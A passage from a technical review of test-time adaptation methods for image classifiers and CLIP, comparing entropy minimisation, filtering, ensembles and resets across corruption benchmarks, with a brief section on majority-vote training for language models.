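Entropy minimisation doesn't help when the model follows the wrong rule. The tiny cow-and-camel classifier gave a cow on sand a score of −0.8, which is a 31 per cent probability of "cow". If the test data contains only cows on sand, entropy minimisation pushes that probability towards zero. The probability would have to rise past 50 per cent, where entropy is highest, to reach the right answer.

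On CIFAR-10-C, Tent gained 13.3 points over the unadapted model. Recomputing the statistics alone, without minimising entropy, gained 12.2 points, so this step accounts for more than 90 per cent of Tent's gain.

### Filtering out unreliable images

Since entropy minimisation reinforces whatever the model already predicts, later methods try to learn only from images that it probably classifies correctly.

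- **EATA** skips images with high entropy and images whose predictions resemble those it has already learned from. It also penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for the original task.
- **SAR** skips high-entropy images as well, and looks for weights at which the entropy stays low even if they change slightly. This makes it less sensitive to the bad images that get through.
- **DeYO** adds a test of whether the prediction depends on the object's shape. It cuts the image into patches, shuffles them, and keeps the image only if the probability of the predicted class falls by enough. With a threshold of 0.3, a fall from 80 to 35 per cent would pass.

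These filters can let through many misclassified images. Nguyen Phuong, Nguyen The Minh and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation*, found that DeYO learned from only about 14 per cent of test images, and that the model had classified just 60 to 70 per cent of those correctly. Each update on the other selected images made the model more confident in a mistake. Their own method also uses images that it flags as probably misclassified, and raises the entropy of the model's predictions on them. It flags an image when the prediction stays the same after shuffling but changes with the image's style, as measured by the averages and spreads of the model's internal features.

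### Training on self-made labels

Test-time training uses a task for which a program can produce the correct labels itself. Niu and colleagues credit Yu Sun and colleagues with introducing this line of work. In its original form, it uses rotation:

1. Before deployment, train a network with a shared body and two heads. One head classifies the picture, and the other predicts whether someone has turned it by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees.
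2. When a test picture arrives, rotate it and train the shared body to recognise the rotations.
3. Classify the picture with the updated body and the unchanged classification head.

The rotation labels are always correct, but predicting them is a different task from classification. If g_rot and g_main are the gradients of the two losses with respect to the shared weights, a small step of size η on the rotation task changes the classification loss by about −η g_rot·g_main. Classification improves only if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. This is plausible for photographs of animals, where recognising that an image is upside down requires finding the legs. A tissue slide has no natural top, so predicting rotation would provide little useful information at a new hospital. The developer also has to add the rotation head before deployment, whereas Tent can adapt an existing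 classifier.

Language models can label unlabelled questions by voting. Majority-vote reinforcement learning samples many answers to each question, treats the most common one as correct, and changes the weights to make matching answers more likely. Niu and colleagues point out that the extra computation used for sampling provides the learning signal.

Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a question 40 per cent of the time, and no wrong answer more than 10 per cent. A vote among 64 samples is then almost certainly right, and training on the result raises the accuracy of single answers. On another question, the model is again right 40 per cent of the time but makes one particular mistake 50 per cent of the time. The vote then picks the mistake about four times in five, and training makes the model worse. Training should therefore first make single answers about as accurate as the original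 vote. Accuracy can rise further only if learning from some questions changes the vote on others.

Agreement is weak evidence of correctness when the question is ambiguous. The coding models discussed earlier often agreed on a wrong program when the task description was flawed, and majority-vote training would have rewarded those programs.

### Equal confidence, unequal accuracy

Entropy depends only on the probabilities, not on which class each belongs to. A prediction of 99 per cent "cow" has the same entropy as one of 99 per cent "camel". Shamsi, Guo and colleagues prove in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) that two classifiers can therefore both reach nearly zero entropy yet give opposite answers on some of the test data. A model that labels every image "cow" with certainty also minimises the entropy.

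To see whether this matters in practice, they ran DeYO five times on ImageNet-C, which applies the same kinds of corruption to larger photographs. The images had severe zoom blur and arrived one at a time. Only the random seed differed between runs.

| Run | Final entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.247 | 45.1% |
| 2 | 0.241 | 34.6% |
| 3 | 0.245 | 41.8% |
| 4 | 0.249 | 32.9% |
| 5 | 0.244 | 37.5% |

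The entropies of the five runs have a standard deviation of 0.003, while the best and worst accuracies are 12.2 points apart. A developer who chose the run with the lowest entropy would get an accuracy of 34.6 per cent, below the average of the five. The adaptation objective is therefore underspecified, like the original training objective.

Zoom blur was an extreme case. On the 14 other corruptions, DeYO's accuracy with this network had a standard deviation of at most 1.7 points. All five runs beat the unadapted network, which scored 27.1 per cent, although Tent and SAR did better, at 49.1 and 50.6 per cent. The runs' weights ended about 0.92 units from the starting point and 0.51 units from each other, so the angle between their paths was roughly 32 degrees. Much of the change in weights was therefore common to all five runs, but the remaining differences were enough to alter the result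 a great deal.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, found a correlation of −0.93 between a model's entropy on a batch and its accuracy on that batch, which seems to favour confidence as a guide. The two findings are compatible. Hard images make a model both less confident and less accurate, so entropy is a good way to compare batches, but it can't show which run is better once a method has driven it down to 0.245 in every run.

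### Combining several adapted copies

Shamsi and colleagues' remedy is to keep several solutions and combine them. Their method starts with three copies of γ and β and shares all the other weights. For every batch, it does the following:

1. Filter the images as DeYO does.
2. Compute each copy's entropy and its gradient g_k with respect to the image, which shows the pixels that the copy's confidence depends on.
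3. Update the copies to reduce their average entropy plus λ times the average of g_j·g_k over all pairs. The second term penalises copies that depend on the same pixels in the same way. (The formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign, but the text describes a penalty.)
4. Average the copies' predictions.

The paper reports gains of 3 to 4 per cent when the stream mixes all 15 corruptions and 2 to 3 per cent when images arrive one at a time. Comparing the method with three copies that have no diversity penalty shows how much of the gain comes from plain ensembling. The table gives accuracy in per cent on ImageNet-C for two networks, a vision transformer (ViT) and a ResNet-50 with group normalisation.

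| Test stream | Network | DeYO | Three copies, no penalty | Three copies, gradient penalty | Share of gain without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed corruptions | ViT | 57.1 | 60.6 | 61.4 | 81% |
| Mixed corruptions | ResNet | 31.4 | 33.1 | 34.4 | 57% |
| One image at a time | ViT | 60.6 | 62.2 | 63.1 | 62% |
| Unbalanced classes | ViT | 62.4 | 62.8 | 63.4 | 47% |
| Unbalanced classes | ResNet | 41.7 | 41.7 | 43.3 | 6% |

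Plain ensembling accounts for most of the gain on mixed corruptions and, for the ViT, on images that arrive one at a time. The gradient penalty matters more when the classes are unbalanced. How the copies are made to differ seems less important. For the ViT with single images, pushing the copies' predictions apart worked slightly better than the gradient penalty (63.4 against 63.1 per cent).

The gains can also be concentrated in one corruption. With single images, the ResNet improved from 44.4 to 46.9 per cent over the 15 corruptions, but fog alone contributed 1.6 of those 2.5 points. DeYO was unstable on fog, averaging 35.1 per cent with a standard deviation of 6.1 points, while the three diversified copies scored 58.9 per cent. The main benefit is therefore protection against occasional bad runs, which a different single method may also provide. On mixed corruptions, SAR scored 38.1 per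 cent with the ResNet, 3.8 points more than the three copies.

Processing 50,000 images took 351 seconds with the diversified copies, 134 with DeYO and 79 without adaptation. *Test-Time Ensemble via Linear Mode Connectivity* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design that needs less computation. It averages the weights of adapted models instead of their predictions, so only one network has to make the final prediction. Models adapted from one pretrained network often remain close enough that the averaged model performs at least as well as they do. Averaging fails when adaptation collapses. In a test with shot noise, Tent's predictions became heavily biased towards certain classes, and averaging made the results worse.

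### Where adaptation helps and where it harms

Averages over a benchmark can hide conditions in which adapting is worse than leaving the model unadapted. Guha Majumdar and Saha therefore compared the methods separately on each of the 75 combinations of corruption type and severity in CIFAR-10-C. The table shows the average gain over the unadapted model in percentage points.

| Corruption | New statistics only | Tent |
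|---|---|---|
| Noise | 25.9 | 28.0 |
| Blur | 14.4 | 15.4 |
| Digital, such as compression | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| Weather | 4.6 | 5.1 |

On the hardest combination, severe impulse noise, Tent raised accuracy from 27.1 to 67.0 per cent. It lowered accuracy on 6 of the 75 combinations, all of them mild changes, such as slightly altered brightness, on which the unadapted model was already at least 90 per cent accurate. The largest of these losses was only about one point, so on this benchmark adaptation is worth using if a developer expects severe corruption, but not if they expect almost none.

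EATA was almost inactive in this study. Its results were on average within 0.09 points of those from recomputing the statistics alone. Guha Majumdar and Saha suggest that its reliability filter left few images to learn from. A more likely cause is the filter for repeated predictions, which rejected any prediction whose cosine similarity to the average of earlier ones exceeded 0.05. A confident prediction among ten classes has a similarity of 1/√10, or 0.32, to an evenly balanced average, so the filter would reject nearly everything. With 1,000 classes the similarity is 0.03, so the same threshold is reasonable.

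Dip and Etemad (2026) varied the number of images per batch in *SPeaR*, where EATA was clearly active. The table gives error rates, in per cent, on the most severe CIFAR-10-C corruptions.

| Method | 4 images | 16 images | 256 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.1 | 43.1 | 43.1 |
| Tent | 58.3 | 24.3 | 19.5 |
| EATA | 33.2 | 22.1 | 17.8 |
| SAR | 45.4 | 25.2 | 22.3 |
| DeYO | 86.3 | 35.2 | 19.3 |

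All four methods roughly halve the error with large batches, but three of them increase it with batches of four. With 100 classes and batches of four, Tent's error was 94.6 per cent, compared with 46.5 without adaptation. Noisy statistics are one cause. Another may be the number of updates, since 10,000 images make 2,500 batches of four but only 40 of 256, and the researchers kept each method's published settings.

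Dip and Etemad's own method, SPeaR, had an error of 24.7 per cent with batches of four. It freezes the network and trains only a scale and a shift for each channel at an early stage, which can be as few as 64 numbers. It also skips batches on which the model is already confident, which should avoid the harm that Tent does to easy images. EATA instead learns only from confident predictions, so researchers disagree about which images provide the best signal.

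SPeaR prevents collapse by penalising a model for predicting some classes more than others. In one comparison, removing this penalty raised the error from 24.0 to 58.7 per cent. But the penalty is designed for balanced classes. If a batch contains only images of cows, a model that labels every image correctly receives the maximum penalty.

Entropy minimisation can fail badly when the test stream is unbalanced. In Shamsi and colleagues' test with extreme class imbalance, the ResNet scored 33.6 per cent on foggy images without adaptation, 1.0 per cent with either Tent or DeYO, and 35.3 per cent with SAR. Three diversified copies scored 15.8 per cent, much worse than the unadapted network.

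The results are different for CLIP, a pretrained model that classifies an image by comparing it with a text description of each class. Huang and colleagues tested more than 20 methods on three kinds of shift, including natural shifts, such as sketches and artworks, and fine-grained tasks, such as telling apart car models or flower species. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Method | What it changes | Natural shifts | Fine-grained tasks | Corruptions |
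|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 57.2 | 63.8 | 25.5 |
| TPS | the vector that represents each class | 63.0 | 65.2 | 27.4 |
| OnZeta | a running estimate of class frequencies | 59.9 | 69.4 | 29.4 |
| Tent | normalisation weights | 57.6 | 64.3 | 26.9 |
| DeYO | normalisation weights, after filtering | 57.9 | 64.3 | 35.0 |

Tent and DeYO hardly help with natural shifts, but DeYO gains 9.5 points on corruptions. Huang and colleagues' explanation is that noise and blur disturb the basic statistics of an image, which normalisation layers can correct, while a sketch differs from a photograph in more abstract ways. For fine-grained tasks, it helps to accumulate information over many test images, because a single image gives little information about how the classes differ.

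A method with good average accuracy can still reduce accuracy on some datasets. TPS raised accuracy on textures from 44.4 to 54.3 per cent but lowered it on cat and dog breeds from 88.2 to 80.7. BCA scored 3.9 per cent on corrupted images, compared with 25.5 for unadapted CLIP.

When images of the same class tended to arrive together, CLIP methods did not collapse, but most gained nothing from the pattern. Two methods built for such streams did benefit, and their advantage grew with the imbalance. They reached 53.5 and 71.0 per cent when the classes arrived completely separately. Imbalance can therefore be useful information for methods designed to use it.

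### Drift and resets

Most of these methods keep their changes from one batch to the next, so mistakes can accumulate. Guha Majumdar and Saha found no collapse in a stream of 256 batches that cycled through six corruptions. When Gaussian noise returned after 160 other batches, Tent's accuracy was 76.4 per cent, up from 74.4 the first time.

Adaptation that works on a short test stream can fail on a longer one. Huang and colleagues tested TPT, which adjusts CLIP's text prompts, without its usual reset after every image. It performed well for the first 500 images, but its accuracy fell below 10 per cent within 2,000 and ended at about 3 per cent. Because TPT makes one update per image, a test with 256 updates would have ended before accuracy fell. Dip and Etemad saw similar failures in a sequence of 15 corruptions with 100 classes. The error of one method, CMF, rose from 39 per cent on the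 first corruption to 98 per cent on the last, while DeYO and SPeaR stayed stable.

Resetting the weights at fixed intervals limits the damage from drift but also discards useful adaptation. SAR treats extreme confidence as a warning sign and resets only when its entropy loss becomes very small. SPeaR and EATA instead penalise large changes from the original model. These safeguards reduce drift, but they do not show whether the current weights are better than the original ones.

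### Choosing the settings

The learning rate can matter as much as the choice of method. In Huang and colleagues' tests, accuracy differed between the best and worst learning rates by 5.3 points for TPT and 7.1 for TPS. A developer without labels cannot measure those differences, and choosing the rate with the lowest entropy would favour collapse.

Published results often avoid this problem because the researchers have labels. Shamsi and colleagues chose the strength of their diversity penalty by trying several values. Accuracy on zoom-blurred images peaked at about λ = 0.3, and they then used that value throughout. Zoom blur was also one of the test corruptions. A developer could instead corrupt some labelled training images and tune the settings on those, but that works only if the artificial corruption resembles the real shift.

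The other solution is to label a few test images. If the best and worst of the five DeYO runs made independent mistakes, the developer would need about 85 labelled images to identify the better one with 95 per cent confidence, and fewer if the runs shared many mistakes. The developer could also weight all five runs by their errors, as HyRe weights heads. With 20 labels, the best run would typically get about 11 times the weight of the worst.
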